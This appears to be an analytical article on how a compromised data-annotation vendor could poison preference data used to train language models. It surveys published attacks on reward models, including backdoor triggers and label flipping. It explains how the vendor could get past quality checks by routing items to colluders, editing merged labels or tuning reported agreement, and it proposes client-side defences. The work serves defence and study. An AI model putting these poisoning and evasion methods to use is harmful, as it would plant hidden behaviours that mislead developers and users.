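# What a compromised annotation vendor could do to AI training data

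## How outsourced annotation works and what the client sees

Data annotation means adding human judgement to the material an AI system learns from, such as by assigning a category to an image, writing a good answer to a question, or judging which of two answers is better. Developers of large language models need more annotation than their own staff can do, so they buy much of it from companies called annotation vendors. The developer is the vendor's client. The vendor hires and trains the workers, hands out the tasks, reviews the results and often reports on their quality. The client therefore depends on the vendor for both the data and much of the evidence of how good the data is.

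Ordinary quality control is meant to catch an honest vendor's mistakes. At a compromised vendor, someone who can influence the data works for an adversary, with or without management's knowledge, and may also influence the quality control. That person could poison the training data, which means deliberately altering it to change what the trained model does. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. Some poisoning aims to shift the model's behaviour in general, for instance by making it favour one kind of answer. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor can behave normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing may miss the backdoor.

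### What the client buys and how it trains on it

The two products that matter most here are demonstrations and preference data. A demonstration is an example answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. Preference data record which of two or more model answers a person judged better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the method of the same name, RLHF, uses both. The developer first trains a language model on demonstrations so that it follows users' questions. The developer then collects preference data and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

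The link between a human choice and a score is usually the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

For example, if A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 would give the same result, because only the difference counts. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses this loss with a small extra term for stability. If the recorded choice is A, the loss is 0.31. If somebody has swapped the label to B, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the score difference is about 2.7 times as strong as with the true label, in the opposite direction. Correctly labeled records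 on similar answers will pull the scores back, so a single swap does little, but the loss treats every record by the same rule, whoever supplied it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of data. The practicum *Natural Language Processing* (2026) notes that standard DPO needs no separately trained reward model. The developer adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen earlier copy of the model as the baseline. A client worried about its data therefore has no separate reward model to examine before the labels start to change the product.

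### One batch, from order to delivery

NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also trains language models, has published detailed accounts of two batches of human feedback that it ordered. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger batch, which contains 40,476 comparisons with three retained judgements each, or about 121,000 judgements. This section follows that batch and draws on other projects for steps that the paper covers only briefly.

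The client picks a vendor, signs a contract and agrees on the instructions with the vendor. Lambert describes these instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. He says a typical preference contract runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and he gives an example of a smaller one that costs about $500,000. In the NVIDIA order, the client also took prompts from two public collections of real chatbot conversations and had a pool of 17 models write the answers, with two different models answering each prompt. The vendors sent back judgements on texts that NVIDIA already held, so any change to those texts would have been easy to spot. But in the earlier order, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators from the vendor Scale AI wrote 5.9% of the answers themselves.

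**Recruitment and training.** The vendor takes over at this stage. Scale AI recruited and managed the annotators for general, scientific and programming tasks, and a second vendor, Translated, did the same for tasks in languages other than English. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. NVIDIA set entry conditions, such as a relevant degree for the scientific tasks and software experience for the programming tasks, and it could publish the share of annotators from each country. A client in this position knows about its workers mostly from what the vendor reports. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) treats this limited view of workers as a basic reason why buyers need quality checks.

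The vendor then teaches the workers to apply the instructions, partly through calibration sessions, which are meetings or exercises meant to get annotators to apply them in the same way. The client usually receives a pass rate. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase were attention tests, and a queue of work could move on to real data only after annotators had passed at least 85% of its tests. Such tests are similar to gold items, which are test questions with known answers, placed unmarked among the real tasks. Gold items measure accuracy only while nobody at the vendor can tell which items they are. In this project, the research team ran its attention tests "in close collaboration with the vendor".

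Task routing determines which annotator receives each item. In the project behind *Safe RLHF*, the data partner assigned the items, trained the workers and collected the finished assignments. There are good reasons to route with care, and Hettiachchi and colleagues review methods that match workers to tasks by past accuracy, results on gold items or personal attributes. The client can see which annotator received each item if the delivery includes an identifier for each annotator, but it does not ordinarily see the routing rule or which available annotators received no items.

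**Labelling.** NVIDIA's annotators rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. Three to five people judged each pair independently. This redundancy guards against one careless or malicious annotator, but less well against whoever picks all of them.

The client's view of the labelling depends on whose software the workers use. A former employee of the outsourcing firm Sama told Arends (*How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, 2026) that her team did its work for Meta entirely inside Meta's own tools, which also tracked breaks and productivity. Sama added only its attendance software, she said. A client with that arrangement can log every click. When the work runs on the vendor's platform, the client gets the logs its contract entitles it to.

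**Review.** The vendor checks the work before the client does. For HelpSteer2, Scale AI gave every annotation at least two human reviews on top of automated checks, and removed annotations by people whom it deemed "untrusted" or who often disagreed with the rest. Together, the vendor and client discarded about half of all annotations. This filtering is standard practice and improved the data, but it also means that someone at the vendor decides which judgements to keep and which workers count as unreliable. A client that receives only the annotations that were kept cannot check either decision.

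**Aggregation.** When several annotators label the same item, their labels have to be combined into one. Majority voting is the simplest and most widely used method. For the larger order, NVIDIA combined the scores itself. It kept the three scores closest to one another, dropped the item if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. A client can do this only if it receives the individual labels. If the vendor combines them, the client gets one label per item and can't see that, for example, one of five annotators disagreed with the rest, whether that person was careless or the only honest one.

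**Quality report and delivery.** The labels come with a set of figures, most often a measure of inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label, usually corrected for chance. NVIDIA used a version of Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for the larger order. For the smaller one, agreement on helpfulness began at 0.465, rose to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and the vendor's removals, and reached 0.791 after the client dropped the items with the widest disagreement. Such a rise comes partly from better work and partly from deleting labels that disagreed. Annotators can also agree on a wrong label, so high agreement does not establish that the labels are correct.

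The client inspects the work last. *Safe RLHF* required the research team to sample at least 10% of every batch the partner had already reviewed, and to accept the batch only if agreement on the sample reached 90%. Rejecting a batch required approval from at least two team members. The strictest version of this check uses audit items, which are ordinary items that the client picks after delivery and has relabelled outside the vendor. At a 10% sampling rate, an order the size of NVIDIA's would need more than 4,000 audit items.

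Even a client that examines its labels closely can be unable to tell why two vendors' results differ. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA noticed that Scale AI's annotators tended to call one answer "better", while Translated's annotators more often gave ratings at or near a tie. They suggest that Scale AI might have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to judge more strongly. They also offer an innocent explanation, that the multilingual prompts given to Translated may have been easier and the answers closer in quality. Because the two vendors had worked on different items, NVIDIA could not determine the cause from the labels alone.

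A client can also judge the data by the model trained on it. Lambert writes that teams hope the data will visibly improve their model by the fourth or fifth week. Checking for that improvement is a sound way to tell whether the money was well spent but a poor way to detect a backdoor, since a batch can raise average performance and still contain a few hundred altered records.

### The industry in 2026

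Vendors differ in how well they know their own workers, and outsiders have trouble finding out which vendors supply which developers. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published by the Dutch research centre SOMO in March 2026, Silva identified some of the suppliers from press reports, union statements and company publications. She cites the business database Crunchbase, which lists almost 500 companies active in AI data collection and labelling. By her count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries, though the list is probably incomplete because it relies only on public sources. Amazon uses 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft use 15 each. Those three figures add up to 48, more than the 30 identified, so the large developers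 must share some vendors, and one compromised vendor could affect several of them.

Some of these firms are outsourcing companies such as Sama, TELUS Digital and Appen, which typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service. Crowdwork platforms such as Clickworker connect clients with large pools of remote freelancers, who are paid per task and only if the client approves the result. A newer group of firms supplies experts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers between AI laboratories and lawyers, programmers, bankers or journalists. These categories are loose. Silva classifies Mercor as a crowdwork platform, and Outlier belongs to Scale AI.

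The expert marketplaces recruit fast. Mercor uses an AI system to interview applicants, and staff then review the interviews. The company told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. The workers learn little about where their output goes. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese text of an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a copywriter who joined several hundred others on a Mercor project. They wrote questions, ideal answers and lists of grading criteria, which then went to reviewers. Managers referred only to "the client", projects ran under code names, and contracts barred workers who guessed the client's identity from telling even their colleagues. This secrecy protects the client's plans, but it also leaves a worker who notices something odd in the data with nobody to tell except the vendor.

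A client can sign with one vendor and receive labels from people two or three contracts away. The US union CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and found them employed through "complex webs of contractors". Arends describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines or through shell companies in tax havens. Clients can also find vendors through cloud providers. Amazon's marketplace, for example, offers third-party annotation vendors to any customer. Amazon screens these vendors for cybersecurity, technology controls and non-disclosure agreements, which helps prevent theft but offers little protection against an insider who alters labels.

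Clients are also buying different kinds of data. Lambert judges that AI-generated answers have largely replaced human demonstrations, but that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and turn to people for new prompts and the hardest tasks. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese survey of the trade from November, reports that demand has moved from labels towards whole tasks, simulated working environments and the verifiers that check whether a model has succeeded in them. Buyers have become stricter in response. They calculate the return on each purchase, compare training runs with and without a dataset, and blacklist suppliers whose data prove to be poor. Micro1 can sell part of its data to several customers at once, at a gross margin of 80 to 90%, according to Inc. Russia, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Any flaw in such a dataset, accidental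 or planted, reaches every customer who buys it.

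## What a vendor can do that a malicious annotator cannot

A malicious annotator can spoil the items assigned to them. Someone higher up at the vendor can do more damage because they can also interfere with the checks that should catch that annotator.

### Levels of access

The table describes typical permissions, which vary with the contract and the software. At a small vendor, one person may hold several of these positions.

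| Position | What it can read | What it can change | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | The instructions and that person's own items | That person's labels and texts | Other annotators' labels on the same items, gold items, review |
| Colluding group | All its members' items | All its members' labels, including the majority on items where enough members meet | Random assignment, which seldom brings members together; the same people agreeing unusually often |
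| Reviewer or team lead | The work of one team, usually with names | Which labels pass, which go back for correction, how the team reads the instructions | A second reviewer from another team; a comparison of labels before and after review |
| Operations manager who routes tasks | Most of the project, often including the gold items | Who labels what, who leaves the project, which labels reach the client | Audit items; assignment logs that the client keeps itself |
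| Intruder in the platform's database | Everything in storage, including gold answers | Any stored label, text or log entry, after the annotator has finished | Audit items; copies of labels that the client received as workers made them; access logs stored elsewhere |
| The whole firm | All of the above, plus the contract and the client's complaints | All of the above, plus the quality report | Audit items, other suppliers, tests of the trained model, an employee who talks |

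An intruder may be able to read more than the operations manager but cannot instruct workers or answer the client's questions, so the rows are not strictly ordered by capability. Comparing what annotators entered with what the client received would also reveal the intruder's changes.

An attacker's capabilities grow most at the level of operations manager, because an operations manager can influence both the work and the records used to check it. Below that position, someone else at the vendor still produces honest records that can contradict the attacker's.

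Some common advice therefore fails when the vendor itself is malicious. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a safety dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs came from only 70 annotators, so four malicious ones could poison nearly 6% of it. The paper recommends using many annotators, each with a small share of the data, and taking the majority vote of many answers per question. Both measures help against four bad annotators. But in the Safe RLHF project, which produced the dataset, the data partner assigned the items. A dishonest manager there would have had some influence over the work of all 70 people, and hiring 700 would not have helped. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) suggests having one annotator write a prompt and another rank the answers, which also protects the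 client only if the attacker does not choose both people.

### The attackers in published work

Security specialists already list labelling services as a target. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Its entry *AI Supply Chain Compromise* includes "Data and its annotations" among the parts an adversary may compromise. A narrower entry, *Data*, notes that building a private dataset often requires an outside labelling service, and that an adversary can poison the dataset by modifying the labels the service generates. *Poison Training Data* adds that poisoned data can arrive through the supply chain or after a break-in. These entries show that specialists take attacks through labelling services seriously, but they cite no case of one and do not distinguish a bad annotator from a bad vendor.

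Most experiments with poisoned preference data describe the attacker as an annotator, but several give this annotator powers that no ordinary annotator has.

Rando and Tramèr model the annotator's real job most closely. Their attacker writes prompts and ranks the two answers a model gives to each, but cannot choose the answers or control later training, when the reward model scores the answers. One person could do this, although the larger amounts of poisoned data in their experiments, up to 4,253 comparisons, would more plausibly come from a group.

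Wu and colleagues let the attacker reverse preference labels but not edit the texts. The attacker may enter through a crowdwork site or an outsourcing firm (they name Sama), or may bribe annotators. They cap the number of reversed labels because malware reaches only some workers' devices, fake accounts are hard to create in bulk, and bribes cost money. All three make it harder to reach each additional annotator. An operations manager at a vendor doesn't face these obstacles, so the cap fits a colluding group better than a vendor. In part of the work, the attacker also sees the entire dataset, which requires a position above the annotators.

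*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) has the same mismatch. It criticises earlier attacks as unrealistic because annotators can usually change only rankings. Its own attacker changes only rankings, but chooses which ones by searching the full preference dataset using a reward model trained on clean data. Someone with an export of the whole project could make that selection, but an annotator who sees one item at a time could not.

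*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) also describes an annotator who can reverse labels but cannot change the prompt or the answers, and who has access to the whole labelled dataset. To derive bounds on the fewest label changes an attack needs, the paper also lets the attacker set the probability that a label favours one answer. If five people judge an item, this amounts to deciding how many of the five votes each answer gets. A single annotator controls only one of those votes, so the assumption fits an intruder in the database or a manager who can decide which labels count.

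Some papers assume a stronger attacker, who can supply whole examples. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which considers public datasets, the attacker adds new preference pairs, including both texts and labels, but cannot control how the developer trains on them. Inside a vendor, anyone who can write answers or insert records at scale has this power. It would have been of little use in NVIDIA's larger order, where the client supplied the texts. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the attacker poisons the dataset of example answers on which an AI laboratory trains its model, to change the model's sentiment towards a chosen person, country or institution. The data still serve their official purpose of making the model more concise. A firm that delivers a complete dataset to specification is in the same position as this attacker.

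*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how attackers on machine learning might collude, comes closest to describing a vendor. It distinguishes data owners, who contribute raw data, from the data provider, who combines it and prepares both the training data and the test data. A vendor resembles the data provider, while an annotator is more like a data owner. A vendor that also supplies the test data can influence how a model is evaluated as well as how it is trained.

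The word "annotator" in a paper doesn't reliably show a client which threat the paper measured. Results that depend on seeing the whole dataset probably overstate what one worker can do, but they are reasonable for a compromised vendor.

### Why the vendor's records cannot clear the vendor

The main argument of this subject has four premises.

1. A check accepts or rejects a batch according to the records that go into it.
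2. For an agreement score, a pass rate on gold items or a review statistic, the vendor writes those records or can edit them before delivery.
3. The vendor knows roughly which results the client will accept, from the contract or from earlier batches.
4. Some set of records contains the poisoned labels and still gives an acceptable result.

A compromised vendor can therefore pass the check, so a pass is very weak evidence that the vendor is not compromised. Passing several such checks is hardly stronger evidence, because the same vendor wrote the input to all of them.

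Bayes' rule puts this in numbers:

odds of compromise after a pass = odds before × P(pass if compromised) / P(pass if honest)

To use invented numbers, suppose a client thinks there is a 1% chance that its vendor is compromised, and an honest vendor passes the agreement check 95% of the time. If a compromised vendor adjusts its records so that it also passes 95% of the time, a pass should leave the client's estimate at 1%, and so should ten more reports of the same kind. If the compromised vendor passes 99% of the time, because it tidies up its figures and honest work is messy, a pass should raise the estimate very slightly. If the client instead runs a check that an honest vendor still passes 95% of the time but a compromised vendor passes only 20% of the time, a pass should lower the estimate to about 0.2%.

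Checks that the client runs itself can also miss an attack. Wu and colleagues tested two filters that a developer could run on delivered preference data, one that looks for statistical outliers and one that removes the records a first model fits worst. They also tested a training method that adds randomness to reduce the effect of bad labels. On safety data with 0.3% of the labels reversed, none of these had a significant effect on the best attacks, though that was a single run on one language model. The training method did better on product recommendations with 10% of the labels reversed, where it cut the success of one attack from 100% to about 60%. Such methods can be worth using, but a filter that finds nothing does not prove that the vendor is honest.

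The second and fourth premises are the most open to dispute. The second is false wherever the client keeps its own records. Sama, for example, could not have rewritten logs kept in Meta's tools. The premise is also only partly true of most insiders. A team lead who poisons data without access to the gold results may well fail a gold check, so the vendor's internal controls are still useful against its own staff. As for the fourth premise, honest annotators disagree about preferences so often that many altered labels could pass as ordinary disagreement. Far fewer could when the answer is a matter of fact, such as whether a program runs.

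A bad agreement score is still a reason to investigate, though the cause will usually be carelessness.

### Evidence that the vendor does not write

A client can obtain evidence independently of the vendor, most directly by labeling some items itself. If it picks those items after the vendor has delivered the batch, the vendor cannot correct them before the audit. However, Wu and colleagues warn that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned preferences, because a reversed label looks like an unusual opinion. In another invented example, a client relabels 400 randomly chosen items from a batch in which 0.5% of the labels are altered. It should expect about two altered items in the sample. If honest people disagree on 10% of such items, there will also be around 40 ordinary disagreements, give or take six, and the two altered items will not stand out. An audit like this can detect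 widespread alteration, but it is weak against a small backdoor unless the client knows where to look.

Labels from another supplier are independent evidence only if both suppliers judge some of the same items and do not share a subcontractor. NVIDIA's two vendors did not judge any of the same items.

The text is very good evidence when the client supplied it, but much weaker evidence when the vendor wrote it. Baumgärtner and colleagues found their poisoned replies so similar to the genuine ones in wording and meaning that they consider detection an ineffective defence. *Phantom Transfer* tests more demanding defences, including some that assume unrealistically good information about the attack, and concludes, in the words of its full title, that poisoning "can survive data-level defences".

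The remaining option is to test the trained model, but ordinary test scores are nearly useless for detecting poisoning. Rando and Tramèr found that reward models kept their accuracy on clean examples even with 10% of the training data poisoned. In one experiment by Baumgärtner and colleagues, the reward model chose correctly on ordinary pairs 71.8% of the time, both with and without the poison. But the clean model preferred a planted reply to the better one in 22.2% of cases, while the poisoned model did so in 87.8%.

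A general shift in behaviour is easier to find than a planted preference for one name, if somebody measures the property that changed. The attack in *RLHFPoison* aimed to make answers longer. The reward model's accuracy on safety fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, but the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (word pieces). A client that tracked length would have noticed. The vendor doesn't control which properties the client tests, which gives the client an advantage as long as it doesn't announce them.

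### What limits the attacker

One problem a compromised vendor still faces is its own staff. A scheme run by the whole firm needs people to carry it out, and any of them may notice something or talk. Annotators may also recognise that the delivered labels are not theirs, if they ever see them. Staff are a weaker safeguard in projects that hide the client's name from them, and when the attacker is an intruder in the database, who needs no accomplices.

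The vendor also knows little about what happens after delivery. It ordinarily sees neither the client's other data nor how much of the final mixture came from its own work. In simulated control tasks and video games, Wu and colleagues found that attacks weakened only slowly as the attacker saw less of the dataset, so withholding data from a vendor is a weak defence by itself. The training method may matter more. Rando and Tramèr found it fairly easy to poison a reward model but surprisingly hard to get the backdoor into the finished language model. Their attack also relied on the developer using the same prompts in both training stages. Baumgärtner and colleagues report that their attack is less effective when the reward model and the language model are trained on separate data. A client can use different prompts or separate data for the two stages without telling its vendors.

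The vendor also cannot easily find out whether an attack has worked until the model is public. After that, anyone can test the model with a few prompts, and the vendor can adjust the next delivery.

Finally, a vendor caught poisoning data would lose the contract and very likely its other customers. This strongly deters an owner who wants to stay in business, whatever they might gain from poisoning the data. It is less of a deterrent to an employee, who can change jobs, and does not deter an intruder.

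## Majority voting when the vendor assigns the tasks

If one person labels each item, an attacker who controls 5% of the annotators can falsify about 5% of the labels. Having several people label each item and taking the majority vote makes this harder, because the attacker's annotators must then cast most of the votes on the same item. How often they have a majority depends on who assigns annotators to items.

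### The odds under random assignment

Let e be the share of the workforce that colludes, and suppose three randomly chosen annotators label each item. The colluders win if they cast exactly two of the three votes, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

P(colluders win) = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

At e = 5%, this comes to 0.725%, so an attacker who wants false labels on 1,000 chosen items should expect to get about 7. With five labels per item, the colluders need at least three votes, and their chance falls to about 0.12%, or roughly 1 item in 1,000. The table extends the calculation to larger groups, assuming that honest annotators always give the right label.

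| Colluding share of the workforce | Chosen items won out of 1,000, one label each | Three labels each | Five labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 7 | 1 |
| 10% | 100 | 28 | 9 |
| 20% | 200 | 104 | 58 |
| 30% | 300 | 216 | 163 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Four malicious annotators among the 70 who made the safety dataset would have controlled the labels on nearly 6% of items. Majority voting over three randomly assigned labels per item would have reduced that to about 0.7%.

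Majority voting protects preference data less, because honest annotators also disagree. Suppose they choose the attacker's favoured answer 20% of the time. With three labels per item, that answer wins on 104 of 1,000 items without any attack, and on about 145 if 5% of the workforce colludes. The colluders have changed the result on 41 items, compared with 7 if honest annotators never chose that answer, because one colluder now needs only one honest annotator who happens to agree. Paying for five labels per item hardly helps, since the colluders still change about 35 results.

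### When the attacker assigns the items

Some of the routing methods that Hettiachchi and colleagues review use an item's earlier labels to choose who labels it next, so an uneven assignment is not suspicious in itself.

An operations manager who controls the routing can send every chosen item to two colluders. Colluders who make up 5% of the workforce would then win all 1,000 votes, compared with 7 under random assignment.

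The damage barely shows in the overall figures. Suppose an order of 40,000 items, with three labels each, is shared equally among 1,000 annotators, of whom 50 collude. To win 1,000 items, the colluders must give 2,000 false labels out of 120,000. If everybody is otherwise right 90% of the time, the accuracy of the whole workforce drops from 90% to 88.5%, which a slightly harder batch could easily cause. Under random assignment, the colluders would have cast about 150 false votes to win their 7 items, or around 21 votes per item, compared with two per item when the vendor routes the items to them.

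The colluders' accuracy would fall further, from 90% to 60%, and a client that could measure each annotator separately would notice. But if the order were ten times as large and the attacker still wanted only 1,000 items, each colluder's accuracy would fall only to 87%, well within the ordinary differences between annotators.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. *Generative Models for Learning from Crowds* (Hong, 2017) points out that it therefore fails when a few experienced workers give the right label and many novices make the same mistake. The usual remedy is to give reliable workers more weight. The standard method is the Dawid-Skene model of 1979, which estimates each worker's reliability from the workers' labels, without any known answers. For items with two possible labels, 1 and 0, the model works as follows.

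1. Start with a guess at the true label of every item, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate two figures for each worker: how often the worker answers 1 when the true label is probably 1, and how often the worker answers 0 when it is probably 0.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability that each item's true label is 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then give the label 1 to every item with a probability above 50%.

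In the simplest case, both labels are equally common and a worker's chance of being right, a, is the same for both labels. That worker's vote then multiplies the odds of the chosen label by a / (1 − a). If two workers who are right 60% of the time answer 0, and one who is right 95% of the time answers 1, the odds in favour of 1 are 19 / (1.5 × 1.5), or about 8 to 1. The correct label is therefore probably 1, even though two of the three workers answered 0.

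With honest workers, Dawid-Skene can help considerably. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) tested it on a public dataset about whether one text follows from another. With five labels per item, Dawid-Skene got 89.9% of the items right and majority voting got 84.5%. With only two labels per item, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than majority voting, probably because it had too little data.

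The model depends on three assumptions. The first is that each worker is equally accurate on every item. The second is that workers make errors independently, so two matching labels count as two separate pieces of evidence. The third is that most workers are reliable. This is needed because the labels alone can't rule out the possibility that every true label is the opposite and every worker who seemed 80% reliable is actually 20% reliable.

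Coordination breaks the independence assumption. When colluders give the same false label, step 3 moves the estimated truth towards it, and step 2 then rates the colluders as more reliable because they agreed with the estimate. Colluders who label most items honestly also violate the assumption of equal performance, because their good record gives their few false labels more weight. If the model rates two colluders at 95% and the honest third annotator at 85%, it will assign the false label a probability of about 98%, so a client that discards uncertain items would keep this one.

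### Experiments with colluding workers

Ueda and colleagues also tested collusion on four public datasets with 10 or 20 labels per item. They added artificial workers who labelled every item, until these workers supplied half of all the labels. When each added worker answered at random, Dawid-Skene withstood this, as did GLAD, a related model that also estimates how difficult each item is. When the added workers all gave the same randomly chosen label, both models and majority voting lost accuracy significantly on all four datasets. The shared label was often right by chance, so deliberately false labels would probably have done more harm.

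The paper also proposes a partial fix, which gives less weight to workers who are likely to answer many items. This consistently improved all three methods against the colluders. However, the artificial colluders had labelled every item, which made them unusually easy to discount. Colluders at a vendor could have the same workload as the other workers.

Much smaller groups can do damage if they choose their labels carefully. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) assumes an attacker who sees all the honest labels and wants both to change results and to keep the malicious workers' estimated reliability high. On a dataset about whether smiles are genuine, with about eight labels per item, the attack changed Dawid-Skene's answers on nearly half of the items when 27% of the workers were malicious. Two malicious workers alongside 64 normal ones changed more than 10%. But on a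 set of tweets with 20 labels each, even 27% malicious workers changed at most about 2% of the answers. The extra labels probably explain part of this difference, but they cannot explain all of it, because a dataset of product comparisons with just three labels per item was also less affected than the smile dataset.

The reliability estimates did not help identify the malicious workers. When 5% of workers were malicious, the model rated them as highly reliable compared with the normal ones. Only attackers who contradicted everyone else on every item received low ratings and had little effect.

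These figures count changed answers, and some of the original answers may have been wrong. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by measuring accuracy against the true labels. It compared eight aggregation methods on synthetic data and two real datasets, one with three answers per task and one with 20. Dawid-Skene was among the most robust methods when malicious workers gave wrong answers on every task, but among the worst on the targeted tasks when they gave wrong answers only on a chosen 10% or 20%. Because these attackers answered everything else correctly, an overall accuracy score can improve during a successful attack. Dawid-Skene's overall accuracy stayed high, and accuracy across all tasks generally rose as the researchers added more attackers.

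The two methods that best resisted the targeted attacks were a neural network for combining answers and a version of majority voting that penalises workers on disputed tasks. The penalty is larger when fewer other workers gave the same answer. Neither method comes with a guarantee, and the paper leaves open whether one is possible for any of the methods it compares.

Averages are vulnerable too. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied numeric ratings, which resemble the scores some clients collect for model answers. The aggregation method gave more weight to workers whose ratings were closer to the combined result. In one dataset, 38 workers had rated the emotion in short texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. Adding four malicious workers, about 10% of the total, produced a mean squared error of 93.69 on the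 targeted texts, which means one malicious rating among eleven typically shifted the result by about 10 points on a 200-point scale. When 20% of workers were malicious, the method gave them more weight than the normal workers.

Fang and colleagues also propose two defences that reduced the error substantially. One divides each item's ratings into groups and takes the median of the group averages. The other removes the workers whose influence on the result makes their ratings look most suspicious. But the experiments ensured that most of the raters on every targeted item were honest. A median can't help once colluders supply most of the ratings, which a vendor that assigns the tasks can arrange.

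The other studies also left it largely to chance which items the malicious workers received. A vendor could always leave this to chance too, so the results are best read as a minimum for what it could achieve with the same workers and the same knowledge, which an operations manager could well have. Hiding the aggregation method from the vendor probably offers little protection. *Blackbox Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* considers attackers who do not know the method and plan their labels against a substitute model. On four real datasets, these attacks worked substantially better than earlier ones with the same budget.

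### A guarantee against a dishonest majority

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that a buyer who personally rates a small number of items can pick out good items even if most of the raters are dishonest, collude with one another and know how the honest ones behave.

In their simplest setting, workers rate the quality of items and the buyer wants to keep the best fraction β, for example the best half of a set of demonstrations. A fraction α of the workers is reliable. The theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%, the average quality of the selected items will be at most ε below that of the truly best ones, provided that:

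- the number of ratings per worker is at least of the order of 1 / (βα³ε⁴)
- the number of ratings by the buyer is at least of the order of 1 / (βε²), apart from a logarithmic factor

The buyer's share of the work does not grow with the size of the dataset. The proof uses the fact that reliable raters roughly agree with each other, so they form one large cluster. At most 1/α clusters of that size can exist, and the buyer can check each one against a few ratings of their own and choose the best.

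Without those trusted ratings, the task is impossible when fewer than half of the workers are reliable. The dishonest workers could imitate the reliable group's pattern of ratings exactly, but with the items shuffled, and the data would not show which group was reliable.

The theorem also requires that each worker receive randomly selected items, that the reliable workers make independent errors, and that the buyer rate after everybody else, so that dishonest workers cannot adapt to the buyer's ratings. A vendor that controls the routing can violate the first condition. The guarantee also covers only average quality. If a client keeps 20,000 demonstrations with ε at 5%, the permitted shortfall is equivalent to replacing 1,000 perfect demonstrations with worthless ones. An attacker who targets a few hundred particular items could stay well within that limit. Halving ε to tighten the limit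 multiplies the required number of ratings per worker by 16.

Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013), in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention*, present a more practical method. They estimate each worker's skill separately from whether the worker is malicious, and they can use gold items to do so. In their experiments, the method was especially useful when a skilled minority worked among many unskilled and malicious people. But they assume that workers cannot recognise the gold items, and they tested the method only against simple adversaries, not against the more evasive ones they also describe, who answer easy questions correctly.

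### When the vendor merges the labels

All of these attacks need colluding workers because the client, or someone it trusts, combines the labels. If the vendor combines them and delivers one label per item, no workers need to collude. Someone with access to the merged file can alter 1,000 labels even if workers cast all 120,000 original votes honestly, and any statistic the vendor computes from those votes will look normal.

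The client can rule out this simple version by asking for every individual label with an annotator identifier and merging the labels itself. An attacker would then have to change at least two of the three votes to change the result on an item where the annotators agreed, and each changed vote would contradict what a real person had entered.

The client's own merging rule can also favor colluding annotators. NVIDIA's rule of keeping the three closest scores is a sensible way to remove one or two eccentric ratings. But if three out of five annotators collude and give the same score, the rule will usually discard the two honest scores.

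### Letting the client draw the assignment

The strongest remedy against hostile routing is for the client to choose the annotators at random. The vendor supplies a fixed list of qualified people. For each item, the client draws names from the list using random numbers the vendor can't predict, sends the item directly to those people, and records their labels as they enter them. In the invented order above, this reduces the number of won items from 1,000 to about 7.

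The client loses some of the benefit of matching items to the best-suited people. It can recover part of this by drawing annotators from suitable groups, so that only programmers label code. The remaining loss may be small, since Hettiachchi and colleagues found that commercial platforms had not widely adopted many of the assignment methods in the research literature. Having to wait for one particular person to finish an item may be a bigger problem.

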